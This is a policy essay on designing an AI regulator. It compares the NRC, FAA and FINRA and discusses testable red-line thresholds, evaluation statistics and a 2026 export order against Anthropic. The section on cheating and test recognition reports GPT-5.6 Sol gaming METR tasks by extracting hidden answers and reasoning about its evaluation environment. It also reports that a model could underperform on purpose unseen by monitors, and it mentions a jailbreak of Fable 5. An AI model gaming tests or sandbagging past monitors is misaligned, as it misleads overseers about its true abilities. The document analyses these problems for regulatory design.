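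Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, told Camacho that the current changes amount to an experiment on whether overregulation was the problem. It is a poor experiment because Congress has also approved $3 billion for advanced reactors, and technology companies now badly want electricity for AI. If construction takes off, it will be hard to tell how much the changes at the NRC contributed.

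For AI, the NRC's record does support one of the critics' points. A body that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products has a reason to keep asking questions. A deadline for the review helps, and so does a fee that does not grow with its length.

### What happened to the NRC's independence

In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review. If the NRC and the White House disagree about a draft, the president decides. The public sees a draft only after the two agree on it, so outsiders cannot tell what the NRC's experts first proposed. One person who knew of the discussions told Camacho that the White House wanted "no daylight" between itself and the agency.

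In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner who had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. Annie Caputo, a Republican, announced her resignation the next month. She gave family reasons, but people who knew her told Camacho that she had also objected to the Energy Department's influence. She had long wanted looser safety rules and faster licensing, so she probably objected to who was making the decisions. Energy Department officials now sit with NRC managers on a committee that is steering the rewrite of the regulations. Three serving officials said the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. If they are right, the separation Congress made in 1975 has largely gone.

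Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman since January 2026, rejects this description. He said that independence does not mean isolation (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*) and argued that the demand for power requires quicker decisions. In May he told senators that the agency would not rubber-stamp designs tested by the Energy or Defense Departments (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). The final rule, issued in October, lets applicants reuse those departments' test data but leaves the safety decision with the NRC. That arrangement is reasonable on paper, but it depends on NRC engineers feeling free to reject the data.

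Some of the changes reduce what the NRC can find out for itself:

- Managers proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%, according to an internal document that CNN saw and Nilsen described. The resident inspectors would stay.
- The NRC will stop running mock armed attacks on plants by 2028, after which the plants will run their own drills under NRC supervision, as Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor* reports.
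- From February 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections, the advisory committee will lose its role in reviewing licence renewals, its three-yearly review of safety research, and its right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) adds that the committee, which may have 15 members, had nine over the past year.

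In July 2026 the NRC also proposed to drop the principle that plants must keep radiation doses as low as they reasonably can, and to use fixed thresholds instead. Fixed thresholds are easier to test, and an AI body would want them too. But two senior Democrats, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, wrote in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) that the NRC was making 27 new rules at once, and asked whether anyone had worked out their combined effect on safety. They also asked for every formal objection that NRC staff had filed against the changes. If the NRC releases those objections, they would be the best available evidence of whether its experts still influence its decisions.

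The NRC's staff had shrunk to 2,477 by June 2026. GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that most of the net loss came from voluntary retirements, so it is hard to call the decline a purge, though one commissioner complained in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people. Most of the officials and outside parties GAO interviewed were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety. There is no evidence so far that any plant has become more dangerous, but accidents are so rare that many years might pass without one even if plants had become less safe.

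Political control has not always made the NRC faster. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but it was still under White House review the following February.

Trump did nearly all of this without a new law. He used his powers over appointments, budgets and the review of rules, and the NRC then changed procedures it had written itself. For example, Congress had set a maximum size for the advisory committee but no minimum, and many of the committee's reviews were required only by the NRC's own regulations. If Congress wants an AI body to keep its inspectors and outside reviewers under a hostile president, it should write their minimum numbers, tasks and access into the statute. It could also require the body to publish its staff's draft of each limit alongside the final version.

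### How the FAA relies on manufacturers' employees

The FAA writes the safety standards for aircraft and certifies each new design. A large airliner has far more parts than the agency's engineers could check, so for decades the FAA has authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees assess their own company's designs, and the company pays them and manages their careers. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at Boeing were part of this system, and fewer than 50 FAA staff worked in the office that oversaw them.

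A good argument for delegating certification work to the manufacturer is that its engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA can save its own engineers for features that are new or especially dangerous. But the FAA has to know which features those are, and it learns this mostly from the manufacturer.

Boeing's 737 MAX updated an airliner first certified in 1967. Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and it promised airlines that their existing 737 pilots would need little extra training. Larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without pilot input. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in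 much the same way less than five months later. The two accidents killed 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, drew on an 18-month investigation and about 600,000 pages of records. It found that Boeing had not classified its MCAS software as critical to safety. According to a passage quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing did this to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. The pilots who flew the aircraft did not know the software existed because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the FAA's consent.

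The FAA also did not receive an important test result. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. Some of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the result but did not pass it on. The investigators called this problem "conflicted representation", one of five causes listed in JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

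The FAA did not always act on what it knew, so better information would not have been enough. Its managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the findings quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. No rule required the FAA to ground the aircraft when the estimate got that high.

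The investigators described the FAA's failure as regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee did not join the report, but the facts about MCAS come largely from Boeing's own records. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. They may well have been right, which is worrying because an aircraft can pass every required check and still have a fatal flaw that none of the checks covers.

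A body that asked AI developers' staff to run its tests would depend on them as the FAA depended on Boeing's. They would decide whether a new model was an ordinary update or needed a full review. Boeing's handling of MCAS shows how a company can make that decision with its launch date in mind. Boeing also gave MCAS more power over the aircraft late in the design, and the FAA never properly reassessed it. AI developers routinely change their models after testing, so a rule on which changes must go back to the regulator would matter even more for them.

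### The 2020 reform and its results

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including later changes to them. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and these employees may speak directly to FAA staff. Supervisors who pressure them face fines. Before the FAA delegates the approval of a critical feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

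These measures closely match what went wrong with MCAS. But Congress left Boeing in charge of the careers of employees who did the FAA's work, even though it protected their right to object. In February 2024, an expert panel that the act set up reported that Boeing still had ways to retaliate against these employees, for example through their pay.

The next serious failure was in manufacturing rather than design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not put back four bolts, though nobody died. The FAA's administrator later admitted that the agency had been too "hands-off" and had focused too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspections. The FAA then put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and limited how many MAX aircraft the company could build each month. In 2019 the agency had already taken back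 from Boeing the job of approving each finished MAX for flight, and in September 2025 it began to return part of that job.

The reform therefore seems to have made it harder to hide a dangerous design from the FAA, without giving the agency a reliable view of the company's other activities. The production cap worked better than most penalties would have, because Boeing could raise output only by satisfying the inspectors. An AI regulator could similarly limit the size of a developer's next training run until the developer had fixed a known problem.

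### FINRA's board and powers

FINRA writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines their firms and punishes those that break the rules. Brokers' fees and fines pay for it. Its staff of around 4,000 oversee more than 3,000 firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency with similar expertise, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

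FINRA can fine or expel a firm and suspend or bar individual brokers. A firm generally has to be a member to sell securities to the public, so expulsion puts it out of that business. However, a federal appeals court has questioned whether FINRA can expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the decision. An AI body could have similar power if Congress made membership a condition of selling frontier models.

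FINRA's board is less independent than people sometimes suggest. Public members hold 11 of the 22 seats on its current list of governors, though FINRA has described them as a majority with 12. Industry members hold ten, including the chair, and the chief executive holds the other. Public members may not have a material business relationship with a broker, but several have spent their careers in finance, including a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a former technology chief of Morgan Stanley and two former directors of the SEC's trading division.

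This experience is useful, and a board of complete outsiders would struggle to question the staff. The way FINRA fills the seats is a bigger problem. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and the board appoints all the other governors, including the public ones, from names its own committee proposes. No elected official takes part. Hassabis wants independent experts to form the majority on his AI Standards Body, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Whether they stayed independent would depend a good deal on who picked their successors.

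Critics think FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time. A frontier AI developer could easily afford a fine of that size. Robinhood's legal chief, a former SEC commissioner, joined FINRA's board in 2026. He serves openly as an industry governor, so the appointment broke no rule.

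Kahn also reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting reviewed public records of complaints and violations and counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers who bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, and FINRA may have had information that was not in the public records. Even so, if the power was needed, it is hard to explain why FINRA labelled no firms.

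The SEC does not always make up for these weaknesses. FINRA and its predecessor missed warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud for years before it collapsed in 2009. SEC examiners had suspected fraud as early as 1997 but had not stopped it either. Having two regulators helps only if both act, and each can fail to act because it assumes the other will.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

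All three arrangements developed around industries that are easier to regulate than frontier AI. Private checkers in particular need a capable agency above them, and the United States does not clearly have one for AI. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's testing centre. In July 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, lost its director after about three months, Kahn reports. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. Replacing him avoided one conflict of interest but deprived the centre of someone who knew the technology.

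AI also changes much faster. An 18-month deadline is ambitious for reviewing a reactor that will run for decades, but a frontier model is usually out of date before then, so a review that long would amount to a ban. The table shows which existing arrangements depend most on each condition.

| Condition | Which model depends on it, and why | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mature measurement | The NRC and the FAA, which judge designs against established tests and decades of operating data | Partly for cyberattack ability, though models soon outgrow the tests; not for loss of control |
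| Many similar products | The FAA, which approves one design for thousands of aircraft, and FINRA, which can compare thousands of firms | No. A handful of developers release models that differ from one another and change often |
| A supervising agency with its own experts | The FAA and FINRA models, in which companies or a private body do much of the checking | Not reliably. The Commerce Department's centre tests models but has had unstable leadership and cannot block a release |
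| Time to finish a review | The NRC, which may take up to 18 months over one reactor | No. A delay of a few months can cost a developer its lead |
| Protection from political pressure | The NRC, whose licences are only as credible as its experts' freedom to refuse one | No. The president can direct or replace the officials who now oversee AI |
| Penalties that companies cannot treat as a cost of business | FINRA, through expulsion; the FAA, through limits on production | Not under current voluntary agreements. Congress would have to create them |

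## Writing a limit that can be tested

A red line for AI has to be precise enough that two competent testers would reach the same verdict on the same model. This precision is harder to achieve than in nuclear power or aviation because AI tests are much newer.

Many proposed red lines are too vague to test. At the London meeting in December 2025, The Future Society recorded support for barring the release of systems with "superhuman persuasion" if they could shift beliefs at a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of users. A tester would have to guess what counts as a shift, how many users make a large proportion and how long to follow them. Participants pointed out that psychological harm often appears late and varies from person to person.

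### Seven decisions, in order

Drafting a testable limit takes seven decisions. Some are technical, and others are political because they depend on values rather than knowledge of AI. The example here is a model that can break into computer networks without human help.

1. Name the harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. This is political, because it puts some harms ahead of others.
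2. State how much risk of that harm is acceptable, for example as a chance per year. This is also political, though engineers can explain what a given number would mean in practice.
3. Choose an ability that stands in for the harm. Nobody can let a model attack a real hospital, so the tester might measure whether it can take over a simulated network. This is mainly technical, but any stand-in leaves out some kinds of harm, and deciding which ones to leave out is political.
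4. Choose the test, including the version of the model, its software tools, its computing budget and the number of attempts. This is technical.
5. Set the score that crosses the line and the margin for error. Engineers can estimate the error. Deciding whether it is worse to block a safe model or to release a dangerous one is political.
6. Fix the consequence, such as extra safeguards, a ban on release or a halt to training. This is political, with technical advice on which safeguards work.
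7. Set a date for review. How fast the test will go out of date is a technical question, but who may change the limit, and in which direction, is a political one.

Exceeding a limit can trigger a consequence milder than a ban. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, consider one for AI systems that automate AI research. They would first specify the level of automation at which severe risks become likely. If a company exceeded that level, the government would give the company incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing research would do more good than harm. A mistaken threshold does less harm when the consequence is this mild, so legislators could reasonably set the threshold lower than they would for a ban.

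### How the NRC set its safety goals

American nuclear regulators worked for two decades without a number for acceptable risk. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it. No method for calculating the risk from a reactor existed until 1975, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). Regulators instead imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required designs that could withstand them.

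After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's outside advisory committee proposed numerical goals. In the NRC's history of the subject, Hossein Nourbakhsh describes setting such criteria as a "predominantly social and political" task and estimating the risks as a technical one. The commissioners consulted industry, universities and public-interest groups at two workshops, tried out a draft for two years from 1983, and adopted a final policy in August 1986.

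The policy's goal is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. The commissioners turned this into numerical limits by comparing it with risks people already faced. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Industry guidance that the NRC later endorsed for new types of reactor converts the accident limit into a 5 in 10 million chance of death a year. This implies that the yearly risk of dying in other accidents is about 5 in 10,000.

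Engineers cannot easily check a reactor design against a death rate, because deaths also depend on the weather, the number of neighbours and how quickly they leave. The NRC therefore uses the frequency of events inside the plant instead. Its benchmark for severe damage to the reactor core is less than 1 chance in 10,000 per year of operation. If the containment building fails in no more than one in ten of those accidents, a large release of radioactivity should happen at most once in 100,000 years of operation. NRC staff estimated from existing risk studies that an early release no more frequent than this would keep prompt deaths within the 0.1% rule.

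The 1 in 10,000 figure was in fact already in circulation in 1980, before the 0.1% rule existed. The commissioners put it in their 1983 draft, dropped it in 1986 and brought it back as a benchmark in 1990. The 1986 policy suggested another stand-in, that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years of operation, but left the term undefined. Staff tried to define it until 1993, when they gave up because they concluded that any definition would make the rule several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. The choice of a round number would in effect have created a new policy.

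The stand-ins also leave out land contamination. The Chernobyl accident showed NRC staff that this could be one of the main harms to society, but in 2000 they still advised against setting a numerical goal for it because their tools for predicting it were too weak. A reactor could therefore meet both health goals and still carry a substantial risk of making a region uninhabitable.

The commissioners did not make any of these numbers a condition of a reactor's licence. Travers (2001), the NRC's executive director for operations, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the safety goal policy "was not a regulation". In 1990 the commissioners judged risk calculations too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They used the goals to check whether the binding engineering rules were strict enough.

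Their caution was justified. The Watts Bar and Sequoyah plants in Tennessee share a design and an owner, but the Union of Concerned Scientists found that early estimates put the risk of an accident at Watts Bar roughly 13 times higher than at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, Watts Bar's risk came out at only twice Sequoyah's. If the NRC had used such estimates as a legal limit, one plant might have passed and the other failed because of how their owner's analysts calculated the risk.

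### Why nobody can yet do this for AI

Congress could start the same way for AI by declaring, for example, that cyberattacks using AI should add no more than 0.1% to people's existing risk of accidental death. Choosing a stand-in for that risk would be difficult, because nobody can calculate how many deaths would follow from a given score on a cyber test. The number depends on how many attackers use the model, what they could have done without it, how well their targets defend themselves and how quickly those targets recover.

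Current tests measure little of this. UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and its tests don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI could not say whether Anthropic's model would be able to attack well-defended systems.

The nuclear method also doesn't cover sabotage, which the NRC left out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. An analyst can estimate how often a valve sticks from thousands of similar valves, but can't estimate sabotage the same way because a saboteur chooses when and where to strike. Much of the danger from AI comes from deliberate misuse, so an AI body would have to start with a problem that the NRC set aside.

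The body will therefore have to choose its first thresholds by judgement, as nuclear regulators did before 1975, and it should say so in the rule. Stating the acceptable risk would still be worthwhile, because engineers could use the number to decide how cautious to be when they are unsure, and the body could use it to correct the thresholds as evidence comes in.

### Ten runs and a limit of one half

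UK AISI's best-known simulated network, The Last Ones, shows what happens when a regulator turns a test into a limit. A model has to take over a company's network in 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. A later saved version of the same model finished in 6 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

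Suppose the law prohibited the release of any model that would finish the task in at least half of all runs. Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed over thousands. If it succeeds in 3 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten runs only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times just as rarely. For 6 successes, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

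Both intervals include one half, so the verdict depends on which number the law compares with the limit.

| Number compared with the limit | Earlier checkpoint, 3 of 10 | Newer checkpoint, 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The observed rate | 30%, may be released | 60%, blocked |
| The lower bound, so the regulator must prove that the model is over the limit | 7%, may be released | 26%, may be released |
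| The upper bound, so the developer must prove that the model is under the limit | 65%, blocked | 88%, blocked |

The test results are the same in every row, but the burden of proof differs. Legislators should set that burden in the statute, not leave it to whoever writes the testing manual. For a harm grave enough to need a red line, the upper bound is the more natural choice, because wrongly releasing a model could do far more damage than wrongly delaying one.

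More runs would reduce disputed cases. If the earlier checkpoint kept succeeding 30% of the time, the upper bound on its success rate would fall just below 50% after 30 runs. The newer one, at 60%, would need slightly more than 100 runs before its lower bound rose above 50%. The law should fix the number of runs in advance, or a developer could stop testing as soon as the result looked good.

In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee suggested another way to handle uncertainty by proposing two numbers for each risk, a ceiling that no plant could exceed and a lower goal to aim for. An AI body could similarly block a model whose lower bound was above the limit and clear one whose upper bound was below it. If the limit fell between the two bounds, the body would do more test runs, up to a set maximum, and then apply a default rule.

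Ten runs are too few even to prove that the newer checkpoint was better. If both versions were equally capable, a gap of three or more successes would appear about one time in four. But UK AISI had other evidence of improvement, because the newer version finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, and the earlier version had never completed it.

The two checkpoints also caused confusion outside the institute. Epoch AI found that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, because they relied on tests of the earlier version, while Anthropic gave its early users the stronger version. A limit should therefore apply to the exact version a developer plans to release, and a limit on internal use should cover every version the developer's staff can run.

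"Half of all runs" is also a poor measure of danger because an attacker can usually try again. At a success rate of 30% per run, three attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success and ten attempts give 97%, if the attempts are independent. For an attacker with time and money, the two checkpoints are almost equally useful. Where an attacker loses little by failing, the limit should be much lower than one half.

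A limit could instead be based on how many steps the model completes. The earlier Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, averaged 16 but never finished. Counting steps would have warned the regulator sooner than counting only complete takeovers, which would have given Opus 4.6 a score of zero.

### Proving that a model almost never succeeds

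For the gravest harms, legislators may want a limit close to zero, such as the hypothetical 1% limit on self-copying. Ten failures in a row would be very weak evidence that a model was under that limit, because a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time. It would fail 100 times in a row 37% of the time.

If a model's true success rate is 1%, the chance of no success in *n* runs is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at 299 runs. A tester therefore needs about 300 runs without a success to rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the rate gives roughly the number of runs needed. If the model succeeds once, the tester needs about 470 runs in total to rule out the same rate.

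This is expensive for long tasks. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each run on its simulated networks, so 300 runs could use 30 billion. Results were still improving at 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more might do better than the test results.

By the same arithmetic, testing alone cannot prove that a model meets a target for acceptable risk. If legislators accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster per year, and attackers made 1,000 serious attempts a year, each attempt could have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of success. A tester would need about 30 million failed attempts in a row to demonstrate that. The body would have to combine test results with other evidence, such as how well the safeguards work and how closely the developer monitors its users.

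### Cheating, test recognition and saturated tests

Scoring rules can cause more error than the statistical error in a measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, by the time a human needs, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

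METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but it would be hard to defend in court as the application of a numerical limit. If the law had set a limit of 40 hours, the model would have passed under METR's usual rule and failed under either alternative.

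How cheating should be scored depends on the harm the limit is meant to prevent. Stealing the answer in a test of useful research shows nothing about a model's research ability, but breaking into the scoring system in a cyber test is evidence of the ability the regulator is worried about. The rule should specify how cheating will be scored and fix the wording of the instructions, because METR believes the wording affects how often models cheat.

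A model may also detect that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI later found that Astra, when told to, could do badly on purpose without its monitors detecting it. A high score is therefore better evidence than a low one, because a model that takes over a network has shown that it can, while one that fails may lack the ability, lack good tools, or be failing on purpose.

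For this reason, a limit should require more than a low score to clear a model. It could also require the developer to supply the model's written reasoning and a version of the model without its trained refusals. METR received both for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also says it might worry more if future models showed less visible misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It does not think ordinary testing before release can settle whether they have, since outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

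Other tests fail because models become too good at them, a problem known as saturation. UK AISI has a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, including six that it expects to take a human expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI kept the budget low partly because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a time horizon. A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a low limit, but not whether it has crossed a higher one.

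The review date should account for how quickly models saturate a test. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models were well above that trend. Even at the estimated rate, that length would grow almost sixfold between annual reviews. The body could instead review a test whenever any model scored above, say, 80%, with a fixed date as a backstop.

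### Computing power, ability or estimated risk

A limit based on the computing power used in training avoids most of these problems, because an inspector can check it against records. But the limit weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

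Limits on ability are more closely tied to the harm and apply equally to efficient and inefficient models. But the developer has to train at least part of the model before anyone can test it. These limits also don't account for safeguards, so two models with the same ability would be treated the same even if one was much better protected.

A limit on estimated risk would account for safeguards, users and likely damage, and would address what the public cares about. But it would give the developer's analysts the most room to reach the answer they wanted, because nobody can check the result directly. NASA's staff could not agree on how to calculate the crew-loss figure for two spacecraft, and AI analysts have far less data.

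The most practical design would use each measure where it is strongest. Computing power would determine which developers have to test, and a measured ability would trigger the duty or prohibition. The statute would set the acceptable risk as the standard for judging whether the threshold and the safeguards were strict enough. Ability tests should also cover smaller models when there is evidence that they are unusually capable.

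The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, already combines the measures in a similar way (CSET, Georgetown University, 2025). Under its safety chapter, developers of models above the Act's computing threshold must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, then compare the result with risk tiers they defined beforehand. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do.

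The developers choose the acceptable level of risk. CSET sees an advantage in making them choose early, because they cannot then adjust their tolerance to suit a model they want to release. But two companies could set very different tiers and both follow the Code. The public might not find out, because developers have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances. The EU can enforce the AI Act, but the Code does not give it a common level of acceptable risk to enforce. A body that sets red lines would have to define the top tier itself.

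### Which parts to fix and which to revise

A fixed limit is harder to weaken under pressure from a company about to launch a model or a president who favours a particular company, and developers can plan for it. But a fixed test for AI could be useless within a year, and a fixed score might turn out to be wrong. The Code of Practice partly avoids this problem. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often calls for methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This keeps the methods current without a new law, though people may disagree about what counts as state of the art.

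The NRC kept its safety goals fixed while changing the measures it used to judge whether reactors met them. Its 1986 policy statement was unchanged as of August 2025, but in that time staff stopped trying to define a large release and adopted measures of core damage and early release for existing reactors. Congress could do the same for AI by defining the harm, the acceptable risk and the burden of proof in the statute and letting the expert body revise the test and the score.

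The body would need constraints on those revisions. The NRC's advisory committee recommended that each lower-level measure be consistent with the one above it, and not so strict that it amounted to a new policy. An AI body should guard equally against measures that are too loose. When it replaced a saturated test, it could run the old and new tests on the same models and set the new cutoff score so that each model stayed on the same side of the line, unless it published a reason for moving one. A revision that loosened the limit should never apply to a model already under review.

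Testing a draft limit on past cases would catch some mistakes before the limit took effect. During its two-year trial, the NRC compared several earlier decisions with the draft goals and found them generally consistent, although the result depended on how staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty. An AI body could apply its draft limit to models that companies have already released. It would have good reason to reconsider the score if the limit would have blocked a model that two years of use had shown to be harmless, or cleared one that had helped attackers.

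ARI's regulator could only tighten its minimum standards. In 1990, by contrast, the NRC's commissioners praised a safety target that reactor companies had set themselves but declined to base new requirements on it. The target was less than 1 chance in 100,000 of core damage per year, ten times stricter than the NRC's benchmark. The decision let companies improve on the minimum without worrying that the improvement would become compulsory, but it also left the minimum unchanged.

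ARI's approach suits AI better in one respect, because safeguards are improving quickly and a fixed minimum would soon be too low. But a complete ban on loosening should apply only to the acceptable risk in the statute. If it also applied to test scores, a mistake like the NRC's large-release figure would become permanent. The body should be able to loosen a score that has proved too strict if outside experts have reviewed the evidence and the body publishes it.

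## Giving the body legal force and access to models

Even a well-drafted limit has no effect until someone can order a developer to follow it. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic such an order without first drafting a limit, and within hours two frontier models were unavailable worldwide.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

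*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The order came about a day later. Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger in detail. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It is still unclear whether anyone independent checked Amazon's claim.

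Lutnick's Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

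It is harder to say whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States may count as having exported it to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights or source code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its best counterargument is distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

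The order was also a poor match for the danger. If the jailbreak helped attackers, it helped American ones too, and Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving them.

One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. Three days later, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and users regained access the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days. De Mooy gives 19, probably because she counts up to the return of access.

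The pressure led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the technique Amazon had reported. But Anthropic (2026) maintained that the technique had only enabled routine defensive work. Without a published standard, nobody outside the talks could tell whether the filter had removed a real danger or just ended a dispute.

No one could rule out a political motive either. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models, and a senior Pentagon official had publicly called Amodei a liar. Rasser doesn't claim that the June order was retaliation. He argues that even a sound technical case needed a procedure for checking it and a proportionate remedy, and he wants Congress to create a security review agency with its own emergency powers. Anthropic likewise said, in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the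 US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process.

### What the Supreme Court left of independent commissions

A statute giving a body this power would also have to settle who could dismiss its members. For 90 years, Congress could protect the members of many commissions by allowing the president to remove them only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended most of that protection on 29 June 2026.

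The case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had dismissed. The court held, by six votes to three, that the commission exercises the president's executive power, so he must be able to remove its members at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the activities the court treated as executive: issuing binding regulations, deciding cases in-house and suing in the name of the United States. A body that enforced red lines would do at least one of these and probably all three.

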